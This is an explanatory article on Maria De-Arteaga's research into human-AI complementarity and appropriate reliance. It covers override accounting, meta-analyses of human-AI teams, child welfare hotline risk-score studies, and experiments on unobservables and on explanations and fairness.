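# Maria De-Arteaga's research on human-AI complementarity and appropriate reliance

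## What complementarity and appropriate reliance mean, and how they are measured

Researchers in human-AI complementarity study decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. Typically, a model estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or a patient to deteriorate, and a loan officer or doctor considers the estimate before deciding. Institutions keep people in these decisions partly for legal and ethical reasons, and partly because they expect people to catch the model's mistakes. Researchers ask whether people do catch them, and whether the person and the model together decide better than either would alone. Maria De-Arteaga works on both questions. Her main experiments use simple predictive models that output a score or a label, so the results do not automatically apply to chatbots and other generative systems.

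De-Arteaga is Colombian and studied mathematics at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia while working as an investigative journalist. She took a joint doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, then became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the McCombs School of Business profile *Maria De-Arteaga*. Esade, a Spanish business school, now lists her as an associate professor in its Department of Data, Analytics, Technology and Artificial Intelligence. In an interview for AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022), she named two streams in her research, algorithmic fairness and collaboration between humans and algorithms. A recurring concern is the gap between what people think an algorithm predicts and what it does predict. She gave the example of a hiring tool whose makers present it as predicting who will succeed in a job, when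 it predicts who would have been hired in the past. In another interview, the McCombs School of Business' *Fighting Bias in Machine Learning*, she said one of her aims is to design algorithms that improve both the quality and the fairness of experts' decisions.

### Complementary performance, reliance and trust

A person and an AI system reach complementary performance when together they do better than either does alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the term when the pair does better than the AI alone. Many experiments test only whether people do better with AI help than without it. This comparison is useful where the law rules out full automation, but it cannot show that the pair is worth having when the AI could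 do the job by itself.

A human-AI team can outperform both the person and the model only if the two make different mistakes. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to two sources. The person and the model may have different information, as when a radiologist can talk to the patient and the model has only the scan, or they may process the same information differently. Much of De-Arteaga's work concerns differences in information, particularly unobservables, which are features that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model.

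Whether the pair realises the gain depends on reliance, meaning whether the person follows or overrides the AI's recommendations. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct recommendations and overrides incorrect ones. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and a person may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or overrule one they trust because they are confident in their own judgement. Measuring reliance therefore requires a record of what people did, not just a questionnaire about trust.

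### Four cases and the accuracy formula

De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl sort AI-assisted decisions into four cases. Accepting a right recommendation is correct adherence, and accepting a wrong one is detrimental adherence. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a corrective override, and rejecting a right one is a detrimental override.

In a yes/no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer necessarily lands on the right one. This makes the bookkeeping exact, as Schoeffer and colleagues set out. The AI is right in two of the four cases, those where the person correctly adheres and those where the person detrimentally overrides:

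AI accuracy = correct adherence + detrimental overrides

The final decision is right when the person correctly adheres or correctively overrides:

joint accuracy = correct adherence + corrective overrides

Each term is a share of all decisions. Subtracting the first line from the second removes correct adherence and leaves

joint accuracy = AI accuracy + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides.

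Complementary performance requires this total to exceed both the AI's accuracy and the unaided person's. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone exactly when more than half of the overrides are corrective. The formula no longer holds with three or more possible answers, because a person can replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose the AI gets 70 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 68. The person then decides with the AI's advice and overrides it 20 times. The table compares someone who is fairly good at spotting the AI's errors with someone who overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Since 30 percent of the recommendations are wrong, only 6 of the second person's 20 overrides are of wrong recommendations.

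| Case | Recommendation | Final decision | Selective overrides | Indiscriminate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | right | right | 64 | 56 |
| Detrimental adherence | wrong | wrong | 16 | 24 |
| Corrective override | wrong | right | 14 | 6 |
| Detrimental override | right | wrong | 6 | 14 |
| **Joint accuracy** | | | **78** | **62** |

The pair scores 78 with the selective person, better than either member alone (70 and 68), and 62 with the indiscriminate one, worse than either alone. Both people overrode the model 20 times, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality; 20 overrides could produce any result from 50 to 90. Even matching the model is demanding, because half of a person's overrides must correct errors. Since the model is right 70 percent of the time, random overrides would do so only 30 percent of the time.

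For complementary performance, the joint score must also be higher than the unaided person's score. If the person could get 80 right alone, a joint score of 78 would beat the AI but would not count as complementary performance.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, which leads to detrimental adherence. A person with this bias who never overrides the AI leaves the pair at exactly the AI's 70. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of useful algorithmic advice, typically after seeing the algorithm err. It leads to detrimental overrides, which can bring the pair below 70.

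A remedy for over-reliance can worsen under-reliance, and vice versa. A warning that makes people more sceptical of all recommendations will increase both corrective and detrimental overrides. In the example above, it would do harm unless more than half of the added overrides were of wrong recommendations. Improving people's ability to tell right advice from wrong does help. The four cases also do not show why a person accepted or rejected a recommendation. Accepting a wrong one shows automation bias only if there was evidence against it to notice, and a person may reject a right one for a sensible reason that happened to be misleading.

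In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found several competing metrics, with no consensus on which to use. Twenty of the experiments used novices, which limits what the results show about experts who use AI tools at work.

### How often human-AI teams beat both members

The largest test of complementary performance before generative AI became common is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis reports the comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, the combinations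 did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

An average does not show how often teams succeed. For decision tasks scored by accuracy, Vaccaro and colleagues report that the human-AI team outperformed the better of the human or AI alone in 140 of 315 effect sizes, or 44 percent. That figure is a rough guide because one experiment can supply several effect sizes, and a positive difference may be too small to matter.

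On average, human-AI combinations outperformed both humans and AI alone when humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was 73 percent accurate at both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI. People classifying bird images were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to defer. This is plausible, but they did not test it in the meta-analysis.

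The pooled effect, compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, also varied by model type. It was −0.59 for shallow models, the category closest to those in De-Arteaga's main experiments, and −0.02 for deep learning models. The studies differed in many other ways, so the gap does not show that simpler models caused the losses.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updates the earlier analysis but covers only generative AI, leaving out simple predictive models. AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never measured the AI by itself. The automated extraction may also contain errors, since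 the human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their agreement makes it hard to attribute the shortfall to older technology.

The result of the 2024 analysis may partly reflect how the experiments were designed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis. In the typical study, people completed a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. Effects were somewhat higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), but neither figure differed credibly from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The re-analysis is weak evidence that feedback works, but it gives a reason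 to run that experiment.

### Disputes over the measures

The four cases classify a decision by its outcome. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case, and a person follows its advice on one that looks ordinary. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as detrimental adherence, even though following the advice was the best choice given what anyone could have known. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate the difficulty of forming correct beliefs about how often the AI is right from the difficulty of choosing well given the information in a particular case.

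They also point out that researchers can interpret the same results in contradictory ways. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person alone gets 60. Together they get 85 right, with 1 corrective override, 6 detrimental overrides and 9 detrimental adherences. This looks like over-reliance because most of the pair's errors come from accepting bad advice, but it also looks like under-reliance because the person would have gotten 90 right by accepting all the advice.

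Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, including the person's own initial answer, and chooses between that answer and the AI's. The floor is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The ceiling is the ideal decision-maker's average score. They divide a real person's shortfall from the ceiling into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely when the two disagree, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the 100-case example, the floor is 70 and the selective person reached 78. If the ceiling were 82, and an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as that person did could reach 81, then 1 point of the 4-point shortfall would be reliance loss and 3 would be discrimination loss. A researcher would then know to help people judge which cases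 to follow the AI in, rather than change how often they follow it.

This is a better basis for judging people. It is also relevant to the meta-analyses. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline that many experiments give participants no way to identify the correct response, so even an ideal decision-maker would fail.

Despite the criticism, the simpler count still describes results accurately. The formula holds regardless of what the person could have known, and it resolves much of the apparent contradiction. In the 90-percent example, the pair scored 5 points lower than the AI alone because the person made 6 detrimental overrides and 1 corrective one. The 9 detrimental adherences were errors the AI would have made anyway, so they are missed gains.

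The count also needs less data, because the decision-theoretic method requires the person's own answer before they see the advice. Laboratory studies often collect this first answer, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real workplaces never do, and that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it. A ceiling calculated only from recorded information may also be too low when people see things about a case that no dataset records, a situation central to De-Arteaga's research.

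Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that complementary performance is a relative score, which compares a ​team with the person and the AI working alone. A person who is right 52 percent of the time and an AI that is right 55 percent of the time achieve it if they are right 58 percent of the time together, while a pair that is right 95 percent of the time does not if the AI alone is right 96 percent of the time. The measure does not account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it took, and an average gain can hide a loss for one group of people. Calculating it also requires the correct answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide what to do about a current patient.

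Researchers can easily fix some of these problems by reporting all three accuracies, the time taken and the results for each group. The dependence on correct answers is harder to avoid, and it is worse where nobody ever learns the right answer or where the recorded outcome captures only part of what matters. Ferrario and colleagues would keep the measure, but treat a record of complementary performance as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, to be weighed with others such as its stability when the AI changes. On this view, a pair's past score of 78 against 70 and 68 gives a patient or a regulator some reason to accept its next decision, provided the cases, the people and the model remain similar.

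## When people know something the model does not

People can improve on a model's decisions when they have information that it lacks. De-Arteaga's main field evidence that they do so comes from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and either screen them in, which sends a social worker to investigate the family, or screen them out. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a pair of predictive models that summarise a family's administrative records in a single risk score. For about a year and a half, a software fault corrupted some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers followed wrong scores.

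### The risk score and the glitch

One of the tool's models estimates the probability that a child will be placed outside the home after an investigation, and the other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again. Their inputs include demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice records and behavioural health records, but not what the caller said. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows workers the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, it adds a "mandatory screen-in" label, but workers can still screen the report out if a supervisor approves.

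The glitch arose because some live database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could miss part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with scores recalculated later. Most were equal or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the label. The analysis excluded families already under investigation and reports that the law required workers to investigate, leaving 11,802 reports.

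Workers changed which reports they screened in after the tool arrived. The overall share stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the agency investigates as many reports as it can. Among reports whose recalculated score warranted the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Workers who followed the score blindly would have treated the two groups alike. Among reports that warranted the label, workers screened in roughly the same share at every displayed score, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

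Workers responded less to scores that were too high. The top band was the only one where they screened in overestimated reports noticeably less often than correctly scored ones. They screened in 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

The investigations suggest that workers had good reason to act on the underestimated reports. In the 11 to 15 band, the agency offered the family services after more than half of the underestimated reports that workers screened in, compared with 15 percent of the other screened-in reports.

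### Other explanations for the pattern

The recalculated score is a properly computed estimate of a child's risk, but it can still be wrong. A worker who departed from a corrupted score may have moved closer to the score the model should have displayed and still made the wrong decision. Researchers also cannot sort these decisions into the four cases of correct and incorrect reliance, because nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the reports that workers screened out.

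The glitch is also an imperfect test of whether people use information that a model could never have had. Workers could look up the correct administrative records throughout, so when the tool counted a family's earlier reports as zero, a worker could open the file and see them. Some of the workers' apparent insight may therefore have come from seeing a correct copy of the same data.

Workers may have given the score little weight in general, rather than noticing when a particular score was wrong. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report that a hotline caseworker gathers information, assesses the family and recommends a decision before running the tool. The caseworker then passes the report to a supervisor, who decides. Giving the score little weight would produce much the same pattern as catching its errors.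 Either way, the faulty scores affected decisions less than they would have if the county had automated screening.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) returned to the glitch in a follow-up with the same main title, using a larger sample and regressions that adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They also showed that features of a case partly predicted the size of the error, so the glitch was not random. Wrongly low scores may therefore have been more common in families that were riskier to begin with.

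Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds that workers screened in a report were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A score that was too low cannot have encouraged them to investigate, so they must have been responding to something else. The odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were also about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score was too low. This is good evidence against blind adherence, although the same agency made these later decisions, and only for families it investigated.

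The follow-up is less reassuring about the mandatory label. Reports that carried the label by mistake were screened in more often than similar reports without it, and investigations of them were less likely to lead to services. Automation bias would produce this pattern. But only 41 reports were mislabelled, and the increase in screening in (p = 0.02) did not meet the paper's significance threshold of 0.01. The sample is too small to show whether workers resisted the mistaken labels or followed them.

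De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that experience may have helped, because these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They asked whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions aligned more closely with the risk score than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. This makes it risky to assume that the Allegheny result will last as staff turn over. It does not establish that newcomers over-rely on the score, because closer alignment includes accepting correct scores as well as wrong ones.

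### Racial gaps and the choice of outcome

Two studies compared workers' decisions in Allegheny County with those the tool would have made alone. Fogliato and colleagues assumed the tool would screen in the same share of reports as the workers did, choosing those with the highest scores, and compared reports involving at least one Black child with all others. Cheng and colleagues assumed it would screen in every report with a score of 15 or more, and compared Black children with white children.

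| Study | Decision-maker | Black children screened in | Comparison group screened in | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| | Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| | Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| | Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| | Tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 |

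In both studies, the gap was smaller for workers with the tool than for the tool alone. The size of the difference depends on the cut-off in the imagined policy. A cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20, though workers had the smaller gap at every cut-off. A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because the groups may differ in how many children need help.

The tool alone did better on accuracy, however. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to screen in as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone would have been right 51.0 percent of the time and workers with the tool were right 46.5 percent of the time, so the pair did not achieve complementary performance.

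However, the figures measure success at the tool's task, which workers did not regard as their own. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors, who said they looked for immediate dangers, such as a child left alone or a caregiver on drugs. In one case, the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20 because the family had a long history with public services. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

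Allegheny County (2024) describes the tool as estimating the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years, but lists its aims as missing fewer cases of likely maltreatment, avoiding needless investigations and making the use of data more consistent. Removal, the observed outcome, captures only part of these aims. A worker who overrides the score may be making an error about removal or pursuing a goal that the training label leaves out, and an accuracy figure does not show which.

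The tool's own effect is harder to determine. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* cites an estimate that the tool cut the Black–white gap in removals among investigated reports from 4.3 to 1.2 percent. But the county introduced the tool for all discretionary reports at once, so any before-and-after comparison depends on the assumption that nothing else changed.

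### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together* by randomising access to a similar tool in a large Colorado county. For 17 months, teams of about five workers screened reports on 4,681 children. They could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for only some households. The score came from a form of logistic regression, a simple predictive model, which relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

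Children in households with a visible score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or 0.034 fewer per child from a base of 0.166. That difference was just short of conventional significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The effects are modest and the evidence for them is not overwhelming, but hospital visits reflect the harm child protection is meant to prevent better than removals do, and they do not depend on the agency's judgement.

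Workers investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. They investigated no more families overall and no more of those with high scores, so the gains did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills analysed notes from team discussions and suggest that the score saved workers effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation and on what had changed at home. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation.

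The trial provides randomised evidence that workers did better with the tool than without it. Complementary performance also requires them to do better than the tool alone, which the trial could not test directly because the county could not legally or practically let an algorithm decide. Grimon and Mills instead estimate that workers with the tool would have outperformed the tool alone.

### Telling people what the model lacks

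The Colorado workers knew what went into the score, and their training included examples of when not to rely on it. One example was a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate whatever the score. Hotline workers elsewhere have told interviewers they were unsure what information their tool had. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to tell people what information a model has. Perceptual complementarity is the kind that comes from a person and a model having different information.

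They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of houses with help from a linear regression model. Participants saw the model's prediction and eight features of each house, only five of which the model used. The researchers had withheld three "unobservables" from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from 81 to 70 percent by the paper's measure. Participants first priced 12 training houses, learning the true price after each, and then 12 test houses without feedback.

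The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first received no prompt about the three missing features. The second received an initial prompt, before training, that named them. The third received the initial prompt and real-time prompts that highlighted the features for every house and suggested taking them into account.

Holstein and colleagues distinguish three types of unobservable:

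- **Unobservables with complementary predictive power** contain information that the model's inputs do not. Adding the materials rating to the model raised its accuracy by 6.2 points, and adding bathrooms raised it by another 4.6.
- **Unobservables with minimal complementary power** predict the outcome well by themselves but overlap with the model's inputs. Adding the type of heating raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.
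- **Unobservables with low variation** hardly differ among the cases a person sees, so experience teaches little about their value. Heating belongs here too, since 10 of the 12 training houses had the same type.

Overlap creates a risk of double counting, in which a person adjusts for something the model's prediction already reflects. Suppose modern heating adds $10,000 to a house's price and 90 percent of newer houses have it. A model trained on the age of houses but not their heating will already include an average of $9,000 for heating in its predicted price for a newer house. Someone who sees that a newer house has modern heating should therefore add only $1,000, because adding the full $10,000 would count $9,000 twice. If the house lacks modern heating, they should subtract $9,000.

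More generally, let X stand for the model's inputs, Z for the unobservable and b for the effect of Z on the outcome. If the effects simply add up, the right adjustment is

b × (Z − the average value of Z among cases with the same X).

A person needs to know how surprising the feature is given everything the model used, which is much harder than knowing whether the feature matters. A designer often cannot work this out for them, because usually nobody has recorded the unobservable. Holstein and colleagues saw no double counting in the experiment, but it was a weak test because heating varied so little that participants could easily learn from feedback to disregard it.

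### Results of the house-price experiment

Participants' predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the sale price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 without prompts, $15,560 with the initial prompt and $20,226 with both kinds of prompt. Neither form of prompting significantly improved accuracy compared with no prompts.

One reason may be that participants did not need to be told what the model was missing. In all three conditions, their predictions reflected the materials rating and the number of bathrooms, and 80 percent of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features when describing their approach. They had only eight features to read and saw the true price after every training house, so they could discover the gaps themselves. Prompts might matter more for hotline workers, who have hundreds of data fields and seldom get such feedback, but the experiment did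 not test this.

The initial prompt alone increased error among participants who had spent less time browsing homes for sale. The effect was small (0.035 on a standardised scale) and only just significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that a single warning made these participants more sceptical of the model without showing them how to correct it, which would be a form of algorithm aversion. Less experienced participants who also received real-time reminders showed no increase in error.

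Prompts did affect how people combined information. The researchers used a regression to predict each participant's answer from the model's output and the three missing features. With real-time prompts, the unexplained variation fell by almost half. The whole change came from more experienced participants, whose predictions had been the hardest to explain. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as experienced people relying more on a combination of the model and the missing features, and less on their own reading of everything else.

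That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. None of the individual interaction terms for experienced participants was significant, so the data do not show that these participants gave more weight to the model or to any particular feature. Their answers became more regular, which could also happen if the prompts merely discouraged eccentric guesses. The three conditions had only 172 experienced participants in total, so a few erratic ones could have affected the result.

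The experiment also had no group that priced houses without the model, so it cannot show that people did better with its help than they would have alone. Participants saw all eight features and learned from 12 true prices, and they might have done just as well without the model. They did beat the model's own predictions, but this is unsurprising because the model lacked two highly informative features. The missing information was also unusually easy to use because it appeared as values in a table, unlike a caller's tone of voice or a patient's distress.

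### Critical use

In the house-price experiment, the model and the participants predicted the same quantity, which had a right answer. At a child maltreatment hotline, the tool predicts only part of what matters to the decision, so comparing each decision with a recorded outcome can count a good override as a mistake. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) propose judging the decision process instead. They define critical use as a person's ability to weigh a model's prediction against knowledge the model lacks. By this standard, the caseworker who wanted to screen out the report about the child in custody was using the tool well, whatever happened to the family later.

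Kawakami and colleagues, who include Holstein but not De-Arteaga, tested whether people can learn this. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening many maltreatment reports quickly, with AI predictions and nothing at stake. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers. Their written reasons show that they used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on it.

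This result is more encouraging than the one for prompts, and it suggests that people may learn something from practice with whole cases that they don't learn from a list of missing features. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't establish that training works better. Resembling experienced workers also doesn't guarantee being right, because novices who learn to disagree with the model as those workers do may also pick up any blind spots the workers share.

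## What explanations do to reliance and fairness

Unlike prompts about missing information, explanations show people what a model used to reach a recommendation. Many researchers and companies present them as a way to catch unfair decisions. They expect a recruiter who sees that a model marked a candidate down for the word "she" to overrule it. Noticing that the model used gender corrects unfair errors only if people then override its wrong recommendations and keep its right ones.

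*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga et al., 2023) reviewed 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness. It found that many do not specify how an explanation would make a decision fairer, or what "fairer" means. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in 2024, used an experiment to test one version of the claim that explanations make decisions fairer.

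### Feature-based explanations and error gaps

A feature-based explanation shows how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. LIME, a popular method for producing them, makes many copies of a text with some words removed and records how the model's prediction changes. It then fits a simple model to those changes to estimate each word's influence. Readers see the result as highlighted text, with one colour for each possible answer and a stronger shade for more influential words.

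Distributive fairness concerns the outcomes of decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues measured it as the gap in error rates between men and women:

gap = |error rate for women − error rate for men|

Their material came from BIOS, a dataset of 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it for *Bias in Bios* (2019) from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They inferred gender from pronouns, so the dataset covers only people described as "he" or "she". Models trained to predict occupation from these biographies tended to recognise women less often than men in occupations where women were scarce.

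Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and a model recognises 60 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men. A recruiter who uses it to look for surgeons will find 12 women and 64 men, so women's share falls from 20 to 16 percent.

Fairness perceptions are people's opinions about whether a model reaches its recommendations fairly. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), a workshop paper that preceded the experiment, proposed that explanations alter fairness perceptions, which alter reliance, which in turn alters the error gap. Earlier studies had each examined only part of this chain. The paper predicted that a misleading impression of fairness would lead people to accept wrong recommendations, and a misleading impression of unfairness would lead them to reject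 correct ones.

### The biography experiment

The researchers recruited 600 members of the public online. Each participant read the same 14 short biographies, saw an AI recommendation for each, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. The researchers chose these occupations because people stereotypically associate professors with men and teachers with women. Participants earned a £0.05 bonus for each correct answer.

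They randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, highlighted task-relevant words or highlighted gendered words. The highlights came from two real logistic regression models, which add up a weight for each word. One model could use only 543 task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only 214 words that predict gender, including "husband", "wife", pronouns and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". The two vocabularies did not overlap.

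From 16,221 biographies not used in training, the researchers kept those of similar length for which both models gave the same recommendation with similar confidence, never above 80 percent. That left 690, which they narrowed to 14 by reading and voting. Because the two models' recommendations were identical, any difference between the two explanation groups came from the highlighted words.

| Person in the biography | AI recommendation | Number of biographies |
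|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | teacher (right) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | professor (right) | 1 |
| Man, teacher | teacher (right) | 1 |
| Man, teacher | professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, professor | professor (right) | 3 |

All six wrong recommendations match the stereotype. Schoeffer and colleagues oversampled these errors because a biased occupation model makes them most often, and the researchers wanted to know whether explanations help people correct them. They placed the two correct recommendations that go against the stereotype among the first five biographies, so that participants would not conclude that the AI called every woman a teacher. Because of this design, the study cannot show how people handle the opposite errors, such as a woman teacher labelled a professor.

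### Flat accuracy, shifting errors

Explanations did not make participants more accurate. They classified 59.5 percent of the biographies correctly with no explanation, 56.9 percent with task-relevant highlighting and 58.0 percent with gendered highlighting. The differences were not significant (p = 0.26). The AI was right on 8 of the 14 biographies, or 57.1 percent, so participants did about as well as they would have by accepting every recommendation.

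These figures do not estimate how well such a team would perform in practice, because the AI's score of 57.1 percent resulted from hand-picking difficult cases and adding errors. On the full set of unused biographies, the task-relevant model scored 0.87 and the gendered model 0.77 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI, so it cannot test complementary performance.

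The highlighting did affect which errors people made. With no explanation, participants mistook about 41 percent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 percent of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. Gendered highlighting cut the gap to 9.7 points. It also narrowed the gap among teachers mistaken for professors, which was 19.0 points with no explanation. Task-relevant highlighting widened both gaps.

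Participants who saw gendered words highlighted were more willing to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also rejected more correct recommendations that a man was a professor. Compared with no explanation, neither the rise in corrective overrides for women (p = 0.083) nor the rise in detrimental overrides for men (p = 0.078) reached conventional significance. The evidence is stronger that gendered highlighting increased detrimental overrides overall, since that rise was significant (p = 0.012).

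Schoeffer and colleagues describe participants' response to task-relevant words as reinforcing stereotypes. Participants shown these words did correct fewer of the AI's errors about men teachers (p = 0.011), but they also called more women teachers professors (p = 0.013), which goes against the stereotype. The results also fit a general lean towards "professor" for every group except women professors. The gaps widened either way, but this second description leaves open whether gender stereotypes were the cause.

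### How a gap can narrow without better judgement

Suppose an AI labels 20 women as teachers and 20 men as professors, and is correct for half of each group. A person who cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones overrides 2 in 10. Then an explanation makes the person suspicious, and the rate rises to 4 in 10.

| | Overrides 2 in 10 | Overrides 4 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
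| Men professors called teachers | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Gap among professors** | **60 points** | **20 points** |
| Women teachers called professors | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Men teachers called professors | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Gap among teachers** | **60 points** | **20 points** |
| Overrides that were corrective | 4 of 8 | 8 of 16 |
| Correct decisions | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Both gaps shrink by two-thirds, but the person is no better at spotting errors. Two more women professors get the right label, and two fewer men professors do. If the person ignored the AI and flipped a coin each time, the expected gap would be zero.

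An employer might still prefer the second column because it spreads errors more evenly between men and women. But the usual reason to have a person check an AI is to catch its mistakes, and a smaller gap between the groups doesn't show that this is happening. Researchers need to report corrective and detrimental overrides for each group as well as the gap.

De-Arteaga's public account of the experiment is blunter than the paper. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a McCombs School article, Gallaga quotes her as saying that explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". Gallaga adds that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were task-relevant, but that these overrides were no more accurate. The results match De-Arteaga's claim about quality, but her claim about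 fairness needs qualifying, because by the experiment's own measure decisions became fairer with gendered highlighting. The paper concludes more precisely that feature-based explanations are an unreliable way to improve distributive fairness, since the effect depends on which words they highlight.

### Perceived fairness and overrides

After the task, participants who had seen explanations rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the AI's procedures were free of bias, that they upheld ethical standards, and that it was fair to consider the highlighted words. The average rating was 3.53 when the explanations highlighted task-relevant words and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered words. Both groups had received the same recommendations, with the same errors, so the difference reflects which words were highlighted, not how well the recommendations treated men and women in these 14 cases.

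People who thought the AI was less fair overrode it more often. Those who rated it least fair rejected 52 percent of its recommendations on average, compared with 31 percent among those who rated it most fair. Corrective and detrimental overrides rose in about the same proportion, so an override by someone who thought the AI unfair was about as likely to be corrective as one by someone who thought it fair.

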